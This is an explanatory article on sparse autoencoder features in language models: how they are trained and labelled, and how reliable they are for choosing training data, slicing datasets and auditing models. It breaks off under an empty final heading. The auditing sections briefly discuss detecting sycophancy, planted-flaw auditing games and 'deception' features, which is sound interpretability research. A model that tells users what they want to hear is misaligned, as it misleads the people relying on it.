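# Sparse autoencoder features as tools for choosing data, slicing datasets and auditing models

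## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean to use one as a tool?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature. Many features become active on something a person can recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers developed the method to explain models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal workings. More recently, people have started using features to pick training examples, divide datasets into meaningful groups, and look for faults in models. These uses require more of a feature than explanation does, because people act on its value.

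### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers, called activations. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, this vector has 1,024 entries, called neurons. Trying to interpret the vector one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing only that this neuron is active tells you very little about the text.

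The usual explanation is superposition. The network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. For example, suppose two neurons store three concepts in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. If only the second concept is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). The first neuron would also be at −1 if the third concept were present instead at the same strength, so that neuron alone cannot distinguish the two. But the dot products of the activations with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the second concept, at the right strength.

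The trick depends on concepts being rare. If the first two are both present at strength 2, the same calculation gives 1, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 0. If all three are present equally, they cancel out and can't be recovered. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements when the useful concepts are sparse, but presented it as much less certain that the exact geometry carries over to real models.

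Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons with mixed meanings. They trace this to the training objective. If a network with a single on-off neuron must predict one of four equally likely tokens, its loss is about 0.8 when the neuron fires for exactly one token and about 0.7 when it fires for two without distinguishing them, so training favors the mixed neuron. They therefore gave up on building readable networks and turned to decomposing ordinary ones after training.

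### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder takes the activations $x$ for one token and computes a number for each feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result, $f_i(x)$, is the feature's activation on that token, and the feature "fires" when its activation exceeds a stated threshold (often zero). The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

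$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. This is the toy calculation again, except that training has to find the directions, without any human labels. There are more features than entries in $x$, often many times more; their number is the dictionary size. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

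averaged over many tokens. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, punishes total activation and so pushes most features to zero. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ the autoencoder could cheat by making activations tiny and directions long, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. A higher $\lambda$ buys fewer active features at the price of a worse reconstruction.

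Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the mathematics of sparse autoencoders, which is older than language models, to decades of work on sparse coding. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to the small Pythia models and found the features easier to describe than neurons, though this advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Bricken and colleagues, working separately, split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionaries had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token.

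The L1 penalty has a side effect that matters to anyone who intends to use the numbers. Take one feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 4. The loss is $(4-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 4 - \lambda/2$, so the penalty shrinks the activation even when the feature is the right one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a TopK encoder. It keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs only the reconstruction term in the loss:

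$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W(x - c)), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The user now sets the number of active features per token directly, but this gives a comma as many as a word that carries a lot of meaning. Later variants divide a total number of active features across a batch of tokens, or learn a separate threshold for each feature.

Neither version's loss rewards features for matching human concepts or affecting the network's output, or rewards the full set of features for being complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whole concepts can therefore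 be missing from a dictionary, and careful later work with its features cannot recover them.

### How features get their labels

A trained autoencoder produces numbered, unlabelled features. Nobody can label a million of them by hand, so a language model writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of text through the network and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they collect 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it fired, mark the tokens responsible and how strongly they fired, and ask a language model for a short description. A scoring model is then given the description and a mixture of snippets, and has to pick out those on which the feature fired. They estimate that writing the labels costs about $200 per million features. The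 method tends to miss features that track something over more than 32 tokens.

A feature's label depends heavily on which snippets the labelling model is given. Snippets with only the strongest activations produce a clear label that is too narrow, while snippets from the whole range can produce one so broad that it means little. Labels also vary in how well they predict a feature's activations. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with an older scoring method, in which a language model predicts the activations from the label and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ranged from 0.57, for a label about the number 5, down to −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object".

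A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score because the scoring method barely penalised labels for covering too much. Someone who used this feature to collect every "stop" in a corpus would miss the other uses without any warning. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use labels that a model wrote after seeing ten snippets on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. The second ten show what the label should exclude. They still had the 200 most important features relabelled before they drew conclusions about differences between models.

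### From tokens to documents

Features fire on individual tokens, but most practical tasks deal with whole documents. Pooling combines a feature's token activations into one number for the document, usually the maximum, the mean or a count of the tokens on which the feature fired.

Suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4.2 and 0.3. The maximum is 4.2 and the mean is 1.125. If a 400-token document has one activation of 4.2 and zeros everywhere else, the maximum is still 4.2, but the mean is only about 0.01. Suppose the same feature has an activation of 0.3 on every token of another 400-token document. The first document scores fourteen times higher by the maximum, but the second scores nearly thirty times higher by the mean. The autoencoder, feature and label are the same in both rankings, so only the pooling rule, which combines token activations into a document score,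 determines which document a user gets.

The right rule depends on the job. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum, which suits a search for anything that occurs even once. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean, so that long test questions do not dominate its statistics. A longer text gives any feature more chances to fire, so a count of active features largely measures length. In Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with responses, *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a text's length and the number of features active in it.

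The model that processes the text, called the reader model, can be different from the one that wrote it. Jiang and colleagues pass documents through Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, and use the resulting features to compare the writing of Grok-4 and other models whose internals they cannot access. These features describe the text as Llama represents it and give no direct information about how Grok-4 works.

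### Three uses

Data selection means choosing which examples to train a model on. Yang and colleagues, at Meta, wanted small but varied sets of instructions. They trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a feature as present in an example if its activation exceeded 10. Their simpler method goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest, keeping each one that has at least one feature not yet recorded and adding its features to the record. If a pass ends with too few examples, the method clears the record and starts another pass. A second method, for larger subsets, skips an example if its features overlap too much with those already recorded.

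Slicing means cutting a dataset into subsets whose members share a property, and an error slice is one on which a model does unusually badly. A single average hides such slices: Bohacek and colleagues cite a mathematics benchmark with an overall score of 54% on which the scores for single topics ran from 27% to 74%. Their own method computes a score for each feature, in which every test question counts in proportion to the feature's mean activation on it:

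$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the model's mark on question $i$, between 0 and 1, and $s_i$ the feature's pooled activation there. Say a feature has activations of 2, 1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. Its ordinary accuracy is two thirds, and its score on this feature is one third. A low score points to a weakness, and the label supplies the name of the weakness. Among the gaps that Bohacek and colleagues found this way was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which earlier studies had already documented.

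Auditing means looking for flaws in a model that nobody has specified in advance. Jiang and colleagues searched the data used in the later training of Tulu-3, an open language model, for unexpected correlations between features. They found that the model had learned from this data to write "I hope it is correct" when answering mathematics prompts in a particular format. This habit is harmless, but the model could have learned a harmful one in the same way. Researchers also test auditing methods in auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

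### What has to hold before anyone relies on a feature

Four links connect a number from the encoder to a defensible decision, and any of them can fail even when the others are sound. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that separate tests are needed for whether a feature has a meaningful description, whether the model's own computation uses it, and whether it is useful for a task.

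The first link, between the feature and its label, depends on precision and recall. Precision is the share of cases where the feature fires that contain the concept. Recall is the share of cases containing the concept where the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues checked precision for a few hand-picked features and found that strong activations were reliably on topic and weak ones less so. They said recall was harder to check because that requires an unbiased sample of texts containing the concept. Recall can be low for structural reasons, such as feature absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of the general one.

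The second link is to something more durable than one training run. An autoencoder starts from random weights, and its maker chooses the dictionary size and the training text. If a feature disappears when someone repeats the training from different random weights, a conclusion that depends on it is shaky. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone gives little reassurance, since a feature can reappear in every run and still have the wrong label.

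A feature may fire on a concept without affecting the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a feature for lying, because a model can represent lying without lying. To test a feature's influence, researchers set it to zero (ablation) or raise it (steering) while the model runs, and watch the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Some features make sense only through their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although no simple description fits the text on which it fires.

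Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and its features need labels. It is therefore worth using only if it does the job better or with fewer resources than a simpler method, such as sorting by length, asking a language model to read the data, or training a linear probe (a linear classifier on the network's raw activations, fitted to labelled examples). Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a supervised probe when the target is known in advance. They think an autoencoder is easier to justify when nobody yet knows what to look for, or when many questions can share one dictionary.

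The three uses do not need these links equally.

| Link | Choosing diverse data | Slicing | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on what its label describes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Survives retraining of the autoencoder | Only the quality of the selection must | Less, if someone checks the slice on new data | Yes, above all when the audit finds nothing |
| Bears on the model's behaviour | No | Only for claims about why the model fails | Yes |
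| Beats a simpler method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard in the first column can be lenient because the selection rule of Yang and colleagues doesn't use labels. It would pick exactly the same examples if all 131,072 feature names were deleted. The rule needs features that separate unlike examples from each other, and the test is whether a model trained on the chosen subset turns out better. A second autoencoder could choose quite different examples and do equally well. Selecting by topic requires a stricter standard. Someone who wants more legal reasoning in the training set, or less abuse, has to select features by their labels, so every error in those labels affects the selection.

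A slice with a bad label can still be used, because a person can read its questions and rename it. That person won't see questions that belong in the slice but are missing because the feature was zero on them, so low recall distorts the estimate of how badly the model does. How much the feature influences the model hardly matters at this stage, because the scores come from the model's actual answers.

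In auditing, a feature needs to be more reliable when it serves as evidence than when it serves as a lead. Once Jiang and colleagues had noticed the Tulu-3 habit, anyone could confirm it without relying on a feature, by sending the model such a prompt and looking for the phrase. A fairly unreliable feature can therefore still supply useful leads, as long as they are easy to check. An auditor who reports that a model is deceptive because a "deception" feature fired has no such check, so the label must be right and the feature must influence what the model does. The hardest claim to support is that a model doesn't have a flaw, because this requires that the dictionary contains a feature for the flaw, that the feature fires whenever the flaw is present, and that nobody has removed it. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used came with descriptions,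 possibly because Goodfire, the company that supplied it, had removed many of the harmful ones before release.

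## Does a feature fire where its label says it should?

The snippets on which a feature fired can show the labelling model that the feature responds to mentions of watermelons and to little else, but not how many mentions of watermelons left it at zero, because the labelling pipeline never collects those mentions. Adding random snippets on which the feature did not fire helps only a little, because few of them mention watermelons. A label can therefore fit every example behind it and still describe far more text than the feature fires on, as with the feature labelled "stop".

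### Two errors and a base rate

Checking the cases where a feature fires measures its precision. Measuring recall requires finding cases of the concept without using the feature. To find them, researchers have chosen concepts that a program can check exactly (such as the first letter of a word), had a language model search a corpus, or had one write new examples.

A label's score depends heavily on the text used to test it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither. A label that mentions only Socrates then gets a perfect score, because the scoring model correctly predicts "does not fire" every time.

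Filling the test set with positive cases solves that problem and creates another, because precision depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept occurs in 500 of 100,000 documents, and a feature has a recall of 60% and fires on 1% of the remaining documents. It returns 300 true cases and 995 false ones. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the share of other documents on which the feature fires, and $p$ for the share of documents that contain the concept,

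$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.005}{0.6 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.995} \approx 0.23$$

On a test set where half the documents contain the concept, the same feature has a precision of 98%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is hard to meet. If documents have 400 tokens and a document counts as a hit whenever the feature fires on any of its tokens, one wrong firing in every 40,000 tokens is enough to wrongly flag 1% of documents.

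A higher threshold removes weak activations, which are wrong more often than strong ones, but it also removes some correct activations. The table continues the example with invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Recall | Share of other documents on which it fires | True cases | False cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80% | 5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| Starting point | 60% | 1% | 300 | 995 | 23% |
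| Higher | 40% | 0.1% | 200 | about 100 | 67% |
| Higher still | 20% | 0.01% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |

The best row depends on the job. The starting point is a good search tool for someone willing to read 1,295 documents, since the concept is 46 times as common among the hits as in the whole collection. It is useless for counting, because it gives 1,295 relevant documents when there are 500. The false positives also distort any accuracy measured on a slice made from the hits, and reading the hits won't turn up the 200 missed documents.

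### Recall on fresh text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured recall without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets on which it fired, including the ten that activated it most strongly in a sample of 2 million tokens. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, asked for ten new texts with the same properties, and counted how many made the feature fire. They left out the label so that they could not mistake a bad label for a bad feature. When they added labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

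They applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well, but among the 1,347 whose labels scored 0.9 or more for predicting their activations, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. The correlation between label score and recall was only 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence of good recall.

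The language model may have written poor imitations, so annotators compared new texts with the original snippets without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real snippets that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated.

Average recall was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. Choosing a large dictionary for its more specific features may therefore mean accepting lower recall.

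These averages probably make the features look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets or that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. The new texts also imitate cases on which the feature already fires. If a feature for words beginning with S never fires on "short", then "short" won't be the marked word in any of its snippets, and the imitations will seldom test it. The score is therefore close to the recall one would measure against an exact label, and recall against the broader label that a user sees is likely to be lower.

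### How a general feature loses some of its cases

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a feature that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. They then looked for the feature whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe. The S feature came from one dictionary and had an F1 of 0.81 (F1 is a score that is high only when precision and recall both are).

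On "short", a feature that responds to variants of that word fired instead. Its direction had about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the probe, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but ablation had no significant effect if Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed along the probe. This is called feature absorption, where a specific feature supplies the information that the general feature would otherwise supply.

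Training favours this arrangement. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, for "starts with S" and "short", so that the model's activations on the word are $s + t$. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, rebuild this exactly and incur an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with the direction $s + t$ also rebuilds it exactly, but its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$ because that direction has length $\sqrt{2}$. The general "starts with S" feature must then stay at zero on "short". Encoder weights of $s - t$ do this, since they give 1 when only $s$ is present and 0 when $t$ is present too. In a TopK autoencoder, merging the two frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

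Absorption can arise whenever one concept always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on four invented concepts, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, absorption affected those two, but the autoencoder still recovered the others. Legal reasoning comes with contract law, and abuse with particular slurs, so the features people most want for filtering have the structure that causes absorption. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the general feature's activation on an absorbed case is exactly zero.

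To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues counted words on which a letter's main features all stayed at zero, the linear probe still detected the letter, and ablation pointed clearly to one other feature. The count is cautious because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share its role. It also does not work in the last layers, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. The researchers found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

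Absorption also affects concepts other than first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) measured it in natural text for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The paper used a softer measure that gives partial weight to features that fire too weakly. On GPT-2, the best of three ordinary designs had an average absorption of 46.4% across these families, though GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards.

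### One concept, many features

A concept can also split into features that are each easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with a lower-case l and another for words beginning with a capital L. This does little harm if the user knows about both, but a user who finds only one may mistake it for the whole concept.

To test for splitting, they train a small linear classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. They chose this cut-off by inspecting examples, where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Later papers have kept the cut-off, including *Tree SAE* (2026), which measures splitting on the same spelling task.

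Some concepts probably split because of their shape. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. A feature has only one direction, and if only one feature can fire at a time, it can come within 10% of the ring's radius on an arc of about 11.5 degrees. Covering the whole ring to that accuracy then takes 32 features. If two could fire together, three would be enough. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a concept with $d$ dimensions, of which at most $k < d$ directions can be active at once, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to

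$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the size of the activations and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed. In a standard autoencoder for Mistral-7B, they selected 77 features for their response to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activation in that set, so no small group of them amounts to "the month feature".

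Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for splits in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in a sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either direction to the model's activations made the same target word more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of feature pairs with closely aligned directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions lay mostly within the other's, which is compatible with absorption. Searching for features with similar directions can therefore find missing pieces of a concept, but it wouldn't have found the "short" feature, whose direction has little to do with the letter S.

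### Features that cover more than their label

The problems described so far reduce recall. Precision falls when a feature covers several things but its label mentions only one, as with Socrates and Los Angeles.

In a milder case, a dictionary has a feature for fruit but none for apples or bananas. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. They calculate when it is the cheaper solution. Suppose $k$ fruits are present at once, each made up of a shared fruit direction of length 1 and its own direction of length $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features rebuild the activations exactly and cost $\lambda k$. A single fruit feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

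$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and $\alpha^2 = 0.4$, the limit is 0.6. Artificial data matched this limit closely. In real dictionaries for Pythia-160M, families of related words followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. Zhang and colleagues obtained these correlations on families they had not used to choose the measure. But they had abandoned the measure they originally registered because it mostly reflected family size, so the result is only suggestive for real dictionaries.

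Zhang and Wang looked for mixed meanings on a larger scale, in more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 features. They tested whether the features that account for most of the activation are also the ones that labels describe best. They gave a language model each feature's label and three snippets, with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the snippets by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest average share of the activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

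That gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven designs, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. A check on artificial data with known concepts, which needed no language model as judge, showed a gap in the same direction. The same quarter also had more near-duplicates. Its features had a median of 1.64 times as many partners with a similar direction as the average active feature. Anyone who ranks features by total activation and reads down from the top will therefore see somewhat more mixed and duplicated features than in a random sample.

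### When the number of active features is fixed

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can drop to zero because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed. Suppose $k$, the number of features kept, is 2 and three features score 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. The autoencoder keeps the first two and sets the third to zero. If slightly different wording changes the scores to 5.00, 0.99 and 1.01, the second feature drops to zero and the third becomes active.

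Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active. They varied $k$ and the dictionary size separately for GPT-2. The features that became less reliable as $k$ rose were the rarer ones, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. With $k$ at 32, 64 and 128, these stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5%, 59.1% and 49.7% of the time. Dictionary size made little difference up to 12,288, the largest they tried. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so someone choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would have picked 128, where the rarer features were least reliable.

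The cause seems to be that many features score close to the cutoff. With $k$ at 128, the last feature admitted and the first one rejected had scores within 0.01 of each other on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% with $k$ at 32. Paraphrasing the input turned off 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it. In one case, a rare feature held the last of the 128 places by a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase that preserved the content, it ranked 155th and did not fire.

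This appears to contradict earlier results, but the studies count different things. Chanin and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active features per token had higher recall and lower precision, and Tian and colleagues also found higher recall. Tian and colleagues start mainly from a feature's strongest examples, whereas Huang and colleagues start from every text on which the feature is active, however weakly. A larger $k$ adds many more weak activations, which a change of wording can remove, but it probably doesn't stop a feature from firing when its concept is strongly present. A user who counts any activation above zero as a hit will include all the weak ones.

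The test has limits. Some rare features track exact wording, so they should change when the wording does. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's token activations before encoding them, whereas most applications encode each token and then pool the results.

### Repairs

Matryoshka training, named after the nested dolls, tries to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the first $m$ features have to rebuild the activations on their own, for several values of $m$:

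$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

If "starts with S" is among the first thousand features and "short" is not, those thousand have to represent the word "short" without its own feature, so leaving "starts with S" at zero would increase the error. The method reduces absorption but does not remove it. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka dictionaries showed substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs on a standard set of benchmarks, though features can remain redundant or mixed. Tian and colleagues saw recall decline with size in seven designs, including Matryoshka dictionaries. Dalili and Mahdavi found no average below 46.4% for three designs, which also included Matryoshka dictionaries.

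Martin-Linares and Ling retrained a Matryoshka autoencoder seven times, each time keeping only the features that mattered most to the model's predictions. Of about 65,000 features, 197 survived. New autoencoders built around them did better on several benchmarks, but 197 features are too few for most searches. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a method that disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the training text that drive absorption, and reports lower absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

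To address the cutoff problem, Huang and colleagues added a loss term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their nearest competitors when someone paraphrases the text. On texts not used for tuning, the share of rarer features that survived paraphrasing in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model, and there was no gain in Gemma-2-9B.

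Dalili and Mahdavi instead combined features during training. Their autoencoder activates groups of six directions together, so one group can represent a whole ring of months. On the spelling task, where they scored every method by single directions, all the main features failed in 8.7% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary design. Average absorption on the ten families fell to 23.9%, though this comparison scores whole groups against single features. Grouping also made it easier to tell which member of a family was present (86.2% accuracy against 68.9%). However, reconstruction was slightly worse, and labels predicted the groups' activations less accurately (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%). A group that covers days, months, years and seasons is harder to describe in a phrase.

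Users can also combine features from an existing dictionary. In the earlier example, suppose a second feature fires on 100 of the 200 missed documents and on another 0.5% of the documents without the concept. Selecting documents where either feature fires gives a recall of 80%, with at most 1,493 false positives and a precision of at least 21%. Lowering the first feature's threshold to reach the same recall cut precision to 7%. The second feature is hard to find, however, because an absorbing feature has a label about something else.

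Rewriting a label takes less work than retraining, but it doesn't change where the feature fires. A feature accurately labelled "words beginning with S, except 'short'" still won't return the documents that contain "short". With a corrected label, a user can at least see that a feature covers only lower-case l, or that it also fires on Los Angeles. But even when Zhang and Wang asked for longer labels on 28 autoencoders, the labels predicted the most active features less well than the others.

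## Would a second autoencoder find the same features?

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. Training again with a different seed produces a dictionary that reconstructs the activations about as well but may divide them into different features. If only one of the two dictionaries has a feature for legal citations, finding that feature depended partly on the choice of seed.

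### Matching the features of two runs

Feature 500 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 500 in another, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Researchers therefore compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance alone would not produce a similarity that high, since in a 768-dimensional space the closest of 16,000 random directions to a given one typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

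The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Suppose features A1 and A2 come from one run, B1 and B2 from another, and their similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both A1 and A2 are nearest to B1. A one-to-one assignment can use B1 only once, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which gives the highest total similarity (1.65, against 1.20 for the alternative). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compute this assignment twice, once for encoder weights and once for decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

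The choice between the two rules makes little difference in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 97.8% overlap between the features the two rules select. For someone who sorts text, it probably matters more whether the comparison includes the encoder, because the encoder determines where a feature fires. Zhang and Wang found that features with similar decoder directions can fire in different places, so a match on decoder directions alone may overstate how much two dictionaries agree about documents.

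### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the features had a counterpart in the other run. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%.

They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. Across all nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight other runs ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So some features reappear nearly every time and others almost never. Features that fired often tended to reappear more, though with many exceptions.

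Features with good labels did not always reappear in the second run. One feature, whose label scored 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the second run fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

Comparing published autoencoders can hide how much their features depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Any agreement between those autoencoders may come partly from that shared seed.

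### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the seed. They measured each feature's chance of reappearing by comparing its decoder direction with its nearest neighbour in each of the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

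Removing groups of unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and made GPT-2 only modestly worse at predicting the next token, while removing groups of stable features did far more damage. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting random groups of each kind to zero, using four times as many unstable features because they fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

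This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but less so about any single rare concept, because the test averages over ordinary text. A feature for an unusual fault would rarely fire on that text, so removing it would barely change the average, even if the fault were serious.

Unstable features aren't simply noise either. A second run with a different seed might learn the opposites of the three evenly spaced directions in the earlier superposition example. The highest similarity between the two sets would be 0.5, so no feature would have a match, yet either set can rebuild every point in the plane.

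Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted well for those of other runs. They also made artificial data from 80 unrestricted features and 20 that lay in a single plane. Training runs recovered the unrestricted features nearly every time, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The shared region in GPT-2 is not small. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features took up 59% to 65% of the available space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. They do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. A shared region is also of limited help to someone searching by label, because labels belong to single features.

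### Does more training data help?

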